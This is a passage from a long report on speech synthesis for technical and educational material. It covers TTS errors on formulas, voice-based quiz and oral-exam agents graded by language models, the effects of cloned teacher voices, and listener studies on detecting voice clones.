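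Listeners often didn't notice that they had misunderstood. They rated the intelligibility of the fraction clips between 3.9 and 4.3 out of 5, but wrote down at least a third of those fractions incorrectly. Asking learners whether a voice is clear is therefore a poor test of whether it conveys the mathematics.

### Why word error rate misses these errors

The speech recognisers used to calculate WER also make mistakes on technical terms. Liu and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3, which is often used to score TTS, got 16.9% of the terms wrong in a separate test. A recogniser they had trained further on scientific speech still got 15.4% wrong, more than the 13.3% that Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash seemed to get wrong. These figures come from different recordings, but the recogniser may well account for much of the model's apparent error. In one transcript, "n-octane" became "and octane", which sounds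 almost the same.

WER scoring can also hide real errors, because programs that compute it often ignore capitalization and remove punctuation before comparing the transcript with the text. Ignoring capitalization is reasonable, since "mRNA" and "MRNA" sound alike, but removing symbols is not. If the text is "x != y" and the voice skips the symbol, a program that reduces both to "x y" finds no error.

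WER also doesn't detect a bad normalization if the normalized text serves as the reference. "E of X squared" matches "E of X squared" perfectly, whichever of the two expressions the author meant. Roychowdhury and colleagues ran their clips through a speech recogniser and found only 10% of characters wrong on average. But these automatic scores barely correlated (below 0.15) with whether listeners wrote down the right formula.

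A larger benchmark points the same way. Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *EmergentTTS-Eval*, wrote 1,645 difficult texts with the help of language models. About 245 of them test complex pronunciation, with web addresses, equations, units, abbreviations and tongue-twisters. Gemini 2.5 Pro listened to two systems reading the same text and chose the better one. One of the two was always OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it won, with ties counting as half:

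win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / comparisons

On the complex-pronunciation texts, a model from ElevenLabs had nearly the same WER as gpt-4o-mini-tts (31.4% against 29.9%), but a win rate of only 14.5%. Deepgram's Aura-2 had a much higher WER (54.5%) but a better win rate (33.8%). The judge is a model and can make mistakes, but over the whole benchmark it ranked eight systems much as human judges did (a rank correlation of 0.905). Error rates around 30% for good systems probably include many harmless mismatches, such as "18" in the text and "eighteen" in the transcript.

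These systems are from early 2025, and scores have since risen. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports an overall win rate of 81.9% on the same benchmark. However, the system's developers first had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, rewrite every text, so the score partly reflects Gemini's work.

### Rules, markup and rewriting

Hand-written rules are the oldest remedy and still work well for predictable material. The same input always gives the same output, and a developer who finds an error can correct the rule. Wong, Alshehri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *PolyNorm* that rule-based systems can be highly accurate, but point to the engineering work they take and the difficulty of extending them to more languages. Rules also fail on anything their writers didn't foresee. When Manku and colleagues tried a rule-based program, WeText, on "$1,890.125375", it put "dollars" after the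 first decimal digit and read the rest as "twenty five thousand three hundred and seventy five".

A pronunciation dictionary corrects single words. Once it has an entry for BRCA, every later mention is pronounced correctly. For longer expressions, authors can add tags to the text using a standard called SSML (Speech Synthesis Markup Language). One tag replaces a written form with spoken words, another gives exact phonemes, and another inserts a pause. An author could leave (E[*X*])² in the text and attach the reading "the square of the expectation of X". SSML gives precise control, but someone has to tag every difficult expression, and the TTS system has to support the tags. *OLaPh* notes that when models work out pronunciation from raw text alone, users can't correct rare words by hand, and fixing them often takes costly retraining. Respelling the word as it sounds may still help.

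Language models handle mixed text better than rule-based systems because they can use the context. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023) put their advantage at about 40%. When Manku and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the complex-pronunciation texts, the win rate of gpt-4o-mini-tts against its own unaided readings rose from 51.7% without normalization to 76.7%. Normalizing the texts with WeText gave 50.1%, which was no improvement. MathReader uses a small language model to turn LaTeX into English before reading mathematics aloud. Its word error rate was 28.1% with this step and 66.3% without it, compared with 51.0% for the read-aloud function in Microsoft Edge on the same documents.

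The rewriting can introduce errors. Roychowdhury and colleagues checked the output by hand and found that GPT-4 had worded 92.9% of its formulas correctly and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 85.9%. One error turned a two-by-two identity matrix into a "one by one" matrix. *TontaubeV1* (2026) describes a TTS system with a rewriting model that users can bypass, and warns that this model may normalize text incorrectly or change the wording. A small change in wording could alter a quiz question.

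Automatic checks don't reliably catch such changes. In *Unlocking Speech Instruction Data Potential with Query Rewriting*, Hei, Yan and colleagues (2025) had several language models rewrite questions for speech and kept the version that came through best when spoken. The share of usable recordings rose from 72% to 93%. They counted a recording as usable if sentence-comparison models scored its transcript as close enough in meaning to the original text. This test tolerates harmless differences in wording, but it would probably also accept one expectation in place of the other.

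Rules can be combined with a language model. In *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of speech in business settings, fixed rules first spell out every run of four or more digits, so "ID7824956" becomes "ID seven eight two four nine five six". A language model then handles abbreviations, symbols and measurements. The rules suit texts full of serial numbers, but they would also turn the year 2026 into "two zero two six".

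For lessons and other fixed material, the safest approach is to have a language model draft the spoken version, have someone who knows the subject check it, and store it with the written one. This isn't possible for answers that a system composes during a conversation, where a separate rewriting step also adds a delay. Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026), in *Ready to Speak*, instead train the answering model to write speakable text directly. Their preferred method worked with as few as ten pairs of good and bad examples and largely preserved the helpfulness of the answers. They tested it on coffee orders and recipes, so it is unclear how well it would work for formulas.

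Giving raw text to the TTS model takes the least work but, based on Xiang and colleagues' results, is the least dependable option. Even a model that normally accepts raw text will probably do better with text that someone has prepared.

### Does a cloned voice read less accurately?

None of these studies compared stock and cloned voices from the same model on the same technical texts, so the effect of cloning on technical accuracy is unknown. Indirect evidence suggests that the effect is small when the voice prompt is good. Removing the prompt from VALL-E's sequential model changed the voice but not the WER. Manku and colleagues compared several voices within each of four systems and found that pronunciation scores varied less from voice to voice than scores in any other category, though most of these were stock voices. Clones can also read scientific text well, as in S³-Bench, where Qwen3-TTS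 spoke the questions in voices copied from short public recordings.

Xiang and colleagues also retrained their model on recordings of four speakers. On ordinary English sentences, its WER was between 1.51% and 1.79%, compared with 1.54% for zero-shot cloning. They didn't repeat the test with formulas or codes.

A poor voice prompt may matter more. When Xiang and colleagues used prompts recorded in echoing rooms, their own model had an error rate of 0.7%, while VoxCPM2 had one of 10.1% even with its noise removal on. A model that gets ordinary words wrong under these conditions is unlikely to do better with chemical names.

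## A quiz agent that speaks, and what a cloned voice adds

Microsoft listed educational learning and chatbots among the possible uses of VALL-E, but VALL-E was only a research demonstration. Agents that quiz learners by voice use other systems, mostly commercial speech services. They also need software to choose each question, recognize the spoken answer and grade it.

### The parts of the agent

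One turn of a spoken quiz has seven steps:

| Step | Receives | Returns | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing or writing a question | Source material, earlier results | Question and reference answer | A faulty or predictable question |
| Rewriting for the ear | Written question | Text that can be spoken | A changed meaning |
| Synthesis | Spoken text, a voice | Audio | A misread term, an unsuitable tone |
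| Listening | Microphone signal | The stretch that contains the answer | Cutting in while the learner thinks |
| Recognition | That stretch of audio | Transcript | A similar-sounding word |
| Grading | Transcript, reference answer | Mark | Rejecting a good answer or accepting a bad one |
| Feedback | Mark, explanation | Reply and updated record | Correcting a mistake the learner didn't make |

After recognition, the agent works only with text, so it can't tell a misheard word from a learner's mistake.

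The simplest source of questions is a pool that people have written. *Quiz-Ifying Education* (Todericiu, Pop and colleagues, 2024) describes a quiz for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that draws 20 questions from a pool of more than 300. The quiz divides the questions equally among the topics a student asks for and among three levels of difficulty.

An agent can also choose questions by what the learner has probably forgotten. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *QuizBot*, present a text chatbot that estimates the probability *p* that a student still remembers an item:

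*p* = *m* / (1 + *hT*)ᶠ

*T* is the time since the last review, *h* and *f* set how fast the memory fades, and *m* depends on the student's ability, the item's difficulty and earlier answers. With *m* = 0.9, *h* = 1 per day and *f* = 0.5, the probability is 0.45 after three days and 0.3 after eight. Because the formula uses earlier answers, a wrongly graded answer also distorts the schedule.

Software can also write the questions. *DesignQuizzer* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from comments on a web forum where people discuss one another's screen designs. It summarises the comments, sorts the sentences into critiques, suggestions and reasons, and picks out keywords such as "button". A text agent then asks about an example design and gives the sorted comments as feedback.

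Automatically written material needs checking. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in a lesson that a language model wrote for Japanese high-school students. A worked example about where to buy a drink allowed only shops within a ten-minute walk. The model wrote that all four candidates qualified, but the table listed one as fifteen minutes away. A teacher corrected this before the lesson. Each statement is plausible alone, so a quick reading could miss the contradiction, and a quiz question based on it would have no right answer.

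Language models are also bad at choosing at random. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe final exams that a voice agent gave to 73 students at New York University. They told the agent to pick one of eight case studies at random, and it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams. After they removed that case, it picked another in 14 of 22 exams, where chance would give about three. Students could have warned one another which case to expect. In the next round, ordinary code drew the case, and no case came up in more than 8 of 37 exams.

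Rewriting a question to be heard takes more than spelling out its formulas, because a listener can't glance back at the text. Ipeirotis and Rizakos instructed their agent to ask one question at a time, never read out lists of options, and repeat a question word for word on request. But in the first round, 31% of its question turns contained two or more questions. A program that detects such turns and makes the model rewrite them cut this to 11%. The agent also kept paraphrasing questions that students had asked it to repeat, which sometimes changed them. Todericiu and colleagues showed program code as an image on the device's screen instead of having it read aloud.

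The listening step has to distinguish a pause for thought from the end of an answer or a lost connection. In the first round at New York University, the agent asked "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence, often while a student was thinking. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't solve the problem, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos plan to use 30.

QuizBot graded answers by converting the student's answer and the reference answer into vectors and accepting the student's answer if their cosine similarity reached 0.9. Ruan and colleagues checked 144 typed answers and found that it had graded 139 correctly (96.5%). It wrongly rejected "ture" for "true" and three answers that were too short, such as "class b" for a class B carbon dioxide extinguisher. It also wrongly accepted "try breast compression only" where the reference was "perform chest compressions only". A language model should handle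 typing errors and short answers better, but it still has to distinguish correct answers from those that are only close to the reference.

### One turn with a misheard answer

Suppose a physiology quiz contains the question "Red blood cells swell in 0.45% NaCl. What is the term for such a solution?" The rewriting step turns "0.45% NaCl" into "a zero point four five percent solution of sodium chloride", and the TTS system reads the question aloud. The learner answers "hypotonic", which is correct because the solution is less concentrated than the fluid inside the cells, so water flows into them.

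The agent's reply then depends on several steps that take place while the learner waits. The times here are illustrative, not measurements:

| After the learner stops speaking | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Silence that marks the end of the answer | 0.8 |
| Final transcript | 0.2 |
| Grade and first sentence of feedback | 0.7 |
| First audio from the TTS system | 0.3 |
| Network and playback | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.2 |

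The longest part of the delay is the silence the agent waits for before replying, and faster computers don't shorten it. If the agent waited two seconds to avoid cutting off hesitant learners, every reply would take 3.4 seconds to begin. VALL-E would also have been too slow for this time budget. At the speed Han and colleagues measured, it would need about four seconds to generate a four-second reply, and playback couldn't start until it finished, so the total delay would be about six seconds.

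Now suppose the recogniser returns "hypertonic", which means the opposite. The grader compares this word with the reference answer and correctly marks it wrong. The feedback step then explains the difference between the two terms to a learner who already knows it. The agent also logs the item as forgotten, exactly as it would if the learner had made the error, and asks it again sooner.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest that a language model can use context to repair some mishearings, though they didn't measure how often. This should work when the transcript makes no sense, as with "and octane" for "n-octane". But here "hypertonic" and "hypotonic" are both plausible answers. A grader that silently changed "hypertonic" to "hypotonic" would also give the mark to learners who really confuse the two, and the question is meant to reveal that confusion.

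The agent can instead check the transcript with the learner before grading. On a screen, it can show "You said: hypertonic" and let the learner correct it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a live transcript in their second round for this purpose. Without a screen, the agent has to ask aloud. It should spell the part that differs, because the two words are as easy to confuse in its voice as in the learner's: "I heard hyper, H-Y-P-E-R. Is that right?" This adds about 5.5 seconds to a turn (a 1.5-second wait, about three seconds of speech and one second for the reply), or nearly two minutes to a 20-question quiz.

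The check must not depend on the grade. If the agent asks only after wrong answers, the check becomes a hint, and a learner who did say "hypertonic" will change the answer. Whether the answers are right or wrong, the agent should confirm either all of them or all those on a list of easily confused terms. If the recogniser transcribes a wrong answer as the right one, the learner can still accept the undeserved mark, so confirmation mainly protects learners who knew the answer.

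Liu and colleagues measured a 16.9% error rate on technical terms. At that rate, a learner who answers 20 one-word questions correctly would lose about three marks if every misheard answer were marked wrong, or about a third of a mark if the learner caught nine in ten of the mishearings.

Multiple choice doesn't remove the problem. Students answer the Alexa quiz with letters, and the quiz asks again if the reply isn't one of the available letters, but it would accept a "B" misheard as "D".

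### QuizBot and the Alexa quiz

Ruan and colleagues compared QuizBot with a flashcard app that selected questions in the same way and at similar difficulty. In their first study, 40 students practised 48 questions twice in each app over five days. In the second, 36 other students chose how to divide their time between the apps. Afterwards, the researchers tested students only on questions they had got wrong beforehand.

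| | Flashcards | QuizBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Same number of repetitions** | | |
| Time per question | 8.9 s | 28.7 s |
| Correct without options | 45.2% | 66.3% |
| Correct with options | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| Correct with options, two months later | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| **Free choice of time** | | |
| Total time | 14.4 min | 38.1 min |
| Correct without options | 38.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct with options | 62.4% | 67.3% |

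All these differences are statistically significant except the last. But QuizBot took three times as long per question. In the same time, a flashcard user could have practised each question about six times instead of twice, and the studies don't show whether that would have worked better than QuizBot. In ordinary use, QuizBot's benefit depends on students choosing to spend more time with it, as they did in the second study.

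It is also unclear how much the conversation contributed. QuizBot made students produce or select an answer, whereas the flashcards let them turn over the card without answering. Retrieving an answer from memory improves retention by itself, so a flashcard app that required an answer might have closed much of the gap. Students typed to QuizBot, so the results don't cover speech recognition or the effect of a voice.

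The Alexa quiz did use speech, but the evidence for it is very limited. Todericiu and colleagues designed it for second-year software engineering students learning Java. They asked three undergraduates and three graduates to complete a 13-item questionnaire. The six evaluators were satisfied with the interface, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone learned more.

### Oral exams at New York University

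Ipeirotis and Rizakos noticed that students who handed in good written work often couldn't explain it in class. Their agent questioned each student about their own project and then a case study. It examined 36 undergraduates in late 2025, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 in spring 2026, for an average of 30 minutes each.

The language models Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and GPT-5 (OpenAI) graded the transcripts. Each scored five aspects from 0 to 4, read the other models' scores and reasons, and revised its own. Claude then wrote the final grade. At first the models' scores differed considerably. In 2025, Gemini gave an average of 16.3 out of 20 and Claude gave 13.0.

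| | 2025, before and after revision | 2026, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| All three models give the same score | 29%, 74% | 49%, 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.90 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider 0.80 good. The models passed 0.80 only after receiving one another's assessments. Agreement also rises when one model's assessment leads the others to a wrong score, so the lower figures better measure independent agreement.

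Agreement between the models also doesn't show that the grades were right. The instructor and an assistant graded all 36 of the 2025 exams too. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's generous ones, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence the other models had cited. The comparison was informal, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they still need independent experts to grade exams without seeing the models' results. For now, a person reviews any exam on which the models still disagree. In 2026, this happened with one exam out of 37.

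The exams were cheap. A $99 monthly subscription covered the speaking time, and grading cost $0.29 per exam in 2025 and about $0.96 in 2026, when a more expensive model wrote the final grades. Beyond the subscription's allowance, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, or $3,400 for 1,000 students. Ipeirotis and Rizakos compare this with $25,000 for two human examiners at $25 an hour each. One examiner would cost $12,500, still well above the agent's cost. The figures leave out supervision and the four to eight hours it took to write a new exam.

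Students filled in a survey before they knew their grades:

| | 2025 (30 replies) | 2026 (32 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| The questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| There was enough time to think | 40% | 56% |
| The agent felt like a fair evaluator | 33% | 56% |
| The exam tested actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| It was more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |
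| Would prefer an oral exam by AI | 13% | 25% |

Most students thought the exam tested their understanding, but a majority still wanted a written one. The ratings improved after Ipeirotis and Rizakos reduced double questions, allowed longer pauses, added the transcript and replaced the voice. They made these changes together, so the survey can't show which helped. Before the exam, several students worried that the agent wouldn't understand their accents. Afterwards, international students instead described difficulty putting their thoughts into English under pressure.

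### What the voice itself changes

In 2025 the exam agent spoke in the cloned voice of one of the course's professors. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had expected a familiar voice to feel natural, but students called it "aggressive" and "condescending". The voice prompt came from a conference speech, and the clone spoke to one nervous student as if addressing a large hall. A calm stock voice replaced it in 2026, and the complaints about the voice stopped. VALL-E also copied the anger in an angry prompt, so the problem may have been the recording more than the professor, and a clone made from a quiet conversation might have worked better.

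Kumoi and colleagues compared synthetic and recorded narration in lessons for 245 first-year students at a Japanese high school. In 2025, the students watched a video with an instructor's recorded voice in May, one with a single synthetic voice in June, and one with a synthetic dialogue between an expert and a novice in July. After the last video, they rated all three for ease of understanding, interest, ease of concentration and overall quality. On all four measures, they rated the synthetic voices about the same as the recorded one, and a statistical test for equivalence supported this result.

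This is weaker evidence than the number of students suggests. The videos covered different subjects, one was twice as long as the others, and students rated the recorded voice from memory after two months. The study did not test what they had learned. The synthetic voices were stock voices from Google, so the result concerns synthetic speech in general and not clones.

Students rated the dialogue format and the single synthetic voice similarly on nine of twelve outcomes. With the dialogue, they felt more confident that they had understood, but they rated the audio lower and found the presentation more effortful to follow. In their comments, they blamed voices that changed between separately generated passages. An agent that generates each question separately could have the same problem.

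Kumoi and colleagues also describe a better-controlled experiment by Deng and colleagues, who randomly assigned 126 undergraduates to videos with a real or AI-generated instructor and a human or synthetic voice. The type of voice had no direct effect on motivation or on how much students remembered. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 447 people scored equally well after human-made and AI-made teaching videos, but enjoyed those with human instructors slightly more.

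Direct tests of a cloned instructor are harder to find. *Generative Lecture* (2025) presents lecture videos that students can interrupt to question an AI clone of the instructor. Test scores rose by 4.83 points with this system and 5.08 with an ordinary video platform, but the difference wasn't significant. The published averages and spreads imply only about twelve people per group, so the true difference could be as much as two points either way. The system also added conversation and a moving image, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown the effect of the voice alone. Some participants felt that the clone kept them company, while one worried that this closeness was misleading because the instructor wasn't there.

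People might also transfer their opinion of a speaker to anything that uses the speaker's voice. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with animated characters. Participants rated a person they knew, then the same character speaking in that person's cloned voice and in a stranger's. The researchers measured the distance between their rating of the person and each rating of the character. If a student gives a lecturer 6 for likability and the character 4, the distance is 2. A smaller distance with the familiar voice than with the stranger's would indicate a transfer.

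For 17 students who heard their own lecturer's voice, the average distance for likability was 1.96, compared with 2.56 for the unknown voice. Agreeableness showed a similar effect, but competence, which matters more for a tutor, did not. Neither effect appeared in a second study, in which 65 people heard the voice of an online personality they followed. Of eight outcomes, including trust and competence, only extraversion changed significantly. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so that result may be due to chance. The clips lasted 14 and 43 seconds, so the studies don't show how a familiar voice would affect students over a whole course.

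Learners can also hear their own voice. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Twin*, built a system that rephrases English learners' speech in better English before an AI conversation partner replies. Twenty Korean adults tried it with their own cloned voice, with a neutral stock voice, and with written corrections instead of rephrasing. On a six-point scale of emotional engagement, the written corrections scored 4.03, rephrasing in the stock voice 4.77, and rephrasing in the learner's voice 4.83. The rephrasing therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the difference between the two voices was not significant. Participants did describe their own voice as motivating in interviews, but Park and colleagues didn't measure learning.

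In their design, a clone made from a learner's English often kept the learner's accent, while a version built from a native speaker's speech was often too fluent for learners to recognise as themselves. The conversation partner also responded to the improved sentence instead of the learner's original. A quiz agent that graded the improved sentence would give the learner marks for corrections the agent had made.

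### Whose voice to use

| Voice | What it could add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | A steady, suitable delivery | A tone or accent that doesn't suit the learners |
| Consenting teacher | Familiarity and a local accent | Learners take the agent's words for the teacher's |
| Learner | A personal model for pronunciation | A stored clone of the learner's voice |
| Public figure | Attention | Apparent endorsement, use without permission |

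A stock voice is the best default. None of these studies shows that a clone helps people learn more, and a stock voice is easy to change if learners dislike it. Developers can also make a stock voice for a particular audience. In *MultiGen*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2025) trained a system with children's voices for three languages of Singapore. Native speakers rated its Tamil pronunciation at 83 out of 100, compared with 55 for an older system, though the tests didn't measure learning.

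Cloning a teacher's voice is easier to justify where no stock voice speaks like the local teachers. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) describes a teacher-education platform that clones a consenting teacher's voice from two to three minutes of speech, partly to preserve the accent and partly to narrate lessons in local dialects. The platform encrypts the voice profiles and watermarks the audio. The teacher still can't check every sentence a live agent will say. If the agent wrongly tells a student that an answer is incorrect, the student hears the mistake in the teacher's voice. Using the clone only for lessons and questions the teacher has approved would avoid this, and the agent could give feedback in a stock voice.

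Cloning the learner's own voice makes most sense for pronunciation, where the sound is the subject. Lo, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech as Golden Speech Generator*, explored using the cloned voice as a personal standard for scoring a learner's speech. In a chemistry quiz, cloning the learner's voice creates a sensitive voice profile without a clear benefit. A public figure's voice is even harder to justify, since followers in the study by Kuch and colleagues showed no gain in trust. Kuch and colleagues advise against using familiar voices by default, and against any use without explicit consent.

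A quiz agent records learners whichever voice it speaks in. At New York University, the students' audio went to ElevenLabs, and the transcripts also went to the three companies whose models graded them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos relied on these companies' privacy terms and didn't audit them. A student who speaks for half of a 30-minute exam provides 15 minutes of speech, enough for 300 three-second voice prompts. For practice quizzes, the agent can delete the audio once the learner confirms the transcript. In a graded exam, the recording may be the only way to prove that the agent misheard an answer, so the school should keep it until the appeals deadline passes and then delete it.

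## How cloned voices deceive people and voice checks

A student who spends half an hour with a quiz agent produces far more speech than a cloning system needs. How much harm someone could do with a clone depends partly on whether it sounds like the student and whether it sounds human. These qualities are easy to confuse, but a slightly robotic copy of a friend's voice may still be recognisable, while a perfectly natural clone may sound like a stranger. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), which disputes the idea that every voice is a unique biometric mark, treats likeness as the newer problem, because synthetic speech can now pass as the speech of a particular person.

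### Does a clone sound like the person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested likeness and humanness on separate groups of listeners, 604 people in all. They used ElevenLabs' instant cloning service to copy the voices of 220 American speakers. Each speaker was recorded answering 32 prompts, and the service cloned the voice from the first two answers.

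In the likeness test, 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same" this often:

| Pair of clips | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% |
| Real recordings of two similar-sounding speakers | 11.1% |

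The last row shows that listeners weren't answering "same" to everything. The clones were not perfect, though, since only 27% of listeners accepted every pair with a clone, compared with 59% who accepted every real pair.

A much larger experiment produced a lower figure. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. The real clips came from online interviews and podcasts, and the clones came from Sonic 3, a commercial system made by the company Cartesia. Each listener heard a real recording of one speaker, followed by a second clip:

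| Second clip | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of a comparable speaker | 26% |
| A clone of a comparable speaker | 27% |

A comparable speaker had the same gender and a similar age and accent. Most of the other judgments concerned blends of two people's voices. "Same" answers became gradually more common as the target's share of the blend grew, from 24% when that share was at most a tenth to 50% when it was over nine-tenths.

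Most of the gap between ElevenLabs' 83% and Cartesia's 59% must come from the tests rather than the clones, because the scores for real voices differ by even more (100% against 69%). In the study by Barrington and colleagues, each speaker recorded all the clips through the same web application, presumably with the same microphone. Tang and Groh used separate interviews, in which the room, the microphone and the speaker's mood could all differ. These differences seem to matter a lot, since listeners accepted 91% of pairs when both clips came from one interview.

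The same difficulty affected the clones in VIPBench. Cartesia's system copied each voice from one interview, and listeners compared the clone with the speaker in another. The fairest measure of the effect of cloning itself is therefore the drop from 69% to 59%, not the 41% of responses in which listeners rejected the clone.

Both studies can also go on a common scale, where 0 is the score of a similar-sounding stranger and 1 is the score of the real person:

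Barrington and colleagues: (83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1) = 0.81

Tang and Groh: (59 − 26) / (69 − 26) = 0.77

This comparison is rough because the first line uses medians and the second uses averages. Still, in both experiments the clones fall about four-fifths of the way from a stranger to the real speaker.

Clones differ widely in how often listeners mistake them for the source speaker, which an average doesn't show. In VIPBench, listeners judged 400 pairs of a clone and its source. The majority answered "different" for 26% of these pairs, and the vote was tied for another 16%. Each pair had only about ten judgments, so some of that variation is chance. The ten most active listeners also supplied 30% of all judgments in the dataset, so the averages depend disproportionately on a few people.

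### When the listener knows the speaker

A fraudster who imitates a relative or a manager has to convince someone who knows the voice. The speakers in VIPBench were famous, but in 78% of judgments the listener failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four. Barrington and colleagues recruited both their speakers and their listeners online. Both experiments therefore mostly measured how well people compare strangers' voices.

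A clone could be more or less convincing to listeners who know the speaker. People often mistake two recordings of one stranger for two different people. They do this less with a voice they know, because they have learned how much it varies. That tolerance might lead them to accept a slightly inaccurate clone, but they also have a detailed memory of the real voice to compare it with.

Some evidence suggests that acquaintances notice flaws. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Then 47 of these participants and 47 strangers rated the clones and real recordings for traits such as trustworthiness and competence. Strangers tended to prefer the clones. People who knew the speaker rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and gave higher ratings when the clone seemed closer to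 the real voice. The ratings don't show whether a clone would have fooled these acquaintances on the phone.

Other results are less reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) mentions a test in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it correctly in only 37% of cases. In *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 Mandarin speakers whether pairs of clips, of acquaintances or strangers, had the same speaker. A clone and its source counted as the same. Participants were right for 92% of pairs with two real clips and 85% of pairs with a synthetic one. Familiarity had no significant effect on accuracy, although they responded about a tenth of a second faster to people they knew. The group was small, and the synthetic voices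 came from a system designed to convert singing, so this is weak evidence either way.

Participants in all of these experiments sat and listened for differences between clips, whereas a frightened scam victim may hear a few seconds of crying and then a caller demanding money. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool when their attention is elsewhere. A parent may not always be able to tell a clone from their child's real voice.

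### Does a clone sound human?

In the second test by Barrington and colleagues, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or made by AI. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. About one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones. Most studies find accuracies between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*

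Accuracy at this level gives little protection because nearly all calls are genuine. If 100 out of 100,000 calls that seem to come from relatives used cloned voices, people as accurate as those Barrington and colleagues tested would suspect about 61 of the cloned calls and about 32,600 of the genuine ones. Fewer than one suspicion in 500 would be correct, and about 39 cloned calls would go undetected.

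Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for an effect that other researchers had found with pictures. People judge some AI-generated faces to be human more often than they do photographs of real people, which is called hyperrealism. Lavan and colleagues used 40 human voices, 40 clones of the same people, and 40 generic ElevenLabs voices that didn't copy anyone. Each of three groups of 50 British listeners heard a different combination:

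| Voices in the test | Human voices judged human | Clones judged human | Generic AI voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Cloned voices sounded about as human as real voices, but not more so. Some individual clones got higher realness ratings than the speakers they copied, though each rating was based on a single sentence.

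Raw percentages mix up two things: how well listeners can hear a difference, and how readily they answer "human". Lavan and colleagues separated them with a measure called *d*′ ("d prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(human voices judged human) − *z*(clones judged human)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. In the test with only human voices and clones, *z*(62%) is 0.31 and *z*(58%) is 0.20, so *d*′ is about 0.1. A *d*′ of 0 would mean listeners couldn't hear any difference. The average for generic voices in the first test was 1.30. The same formula gives about 0.7 for the results of Barrington and colleagues, so their listeners could tell clones from people somewhat better.

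How the clips were prepared may explain why. Lavan and colleagues used only sentences that people had read aloud, and removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings, human and synthetic. They also gave the cloning service about four minutes of speech per person. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous answers. Every listener correctly judged six of their clips. All six were real, and five were unscripted, with audible mouth clicks and several "ums". Clean, scripted speech lacks these irregularities, which make a human speaker easy to recognise.

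Listeners judged the same human recordings to be human 81% of the time when they heard them among generic voices, but 62% of the time when they heard them among clones. They apparently judge a voice by comparing it with the others they have heard, so convincing clones make them more likely to doubt real voices.

This may already be happening outside the laboratory. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game of spotting fake audio, and compared them with results from the same game in 2021:

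| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips judged fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips judged real | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Players spotted fakes almost as well as before but now distrusted more than a third of the genuine recordings. Müller and Choong conclude that doubt about real speech may be a bigger danger than deception. A witness's recording or a real emergency call is less useful if people routinely suspect it.

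Part of the drop could come from a change in the real clips. Some of those in the 2026 game came from In-The-Wild, a collection published in 2022, so they can't all be the same as in 2021. If the newer clips are noisier or more varied, players in 2021 might also have rejected more of them. The players were also volunteers who knew they were listening for fakes.

The stable score for fakes also masks a change, because it averages over 138 systems, many of them old. Players identified as fake 76.8% of clips from flow-matching systems and 75.4% from older designs like Tacotron 2, but only 65.9% from codec language models such as VALL-E and 61.3% from commercial services. The systems that a fraudster could most easily use today are therefore among the hardest to detect. The game showed difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which lowers the overall average but doesn't explain why some types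 of system were harder to spot than others.

### Can people learn to hear the difference?

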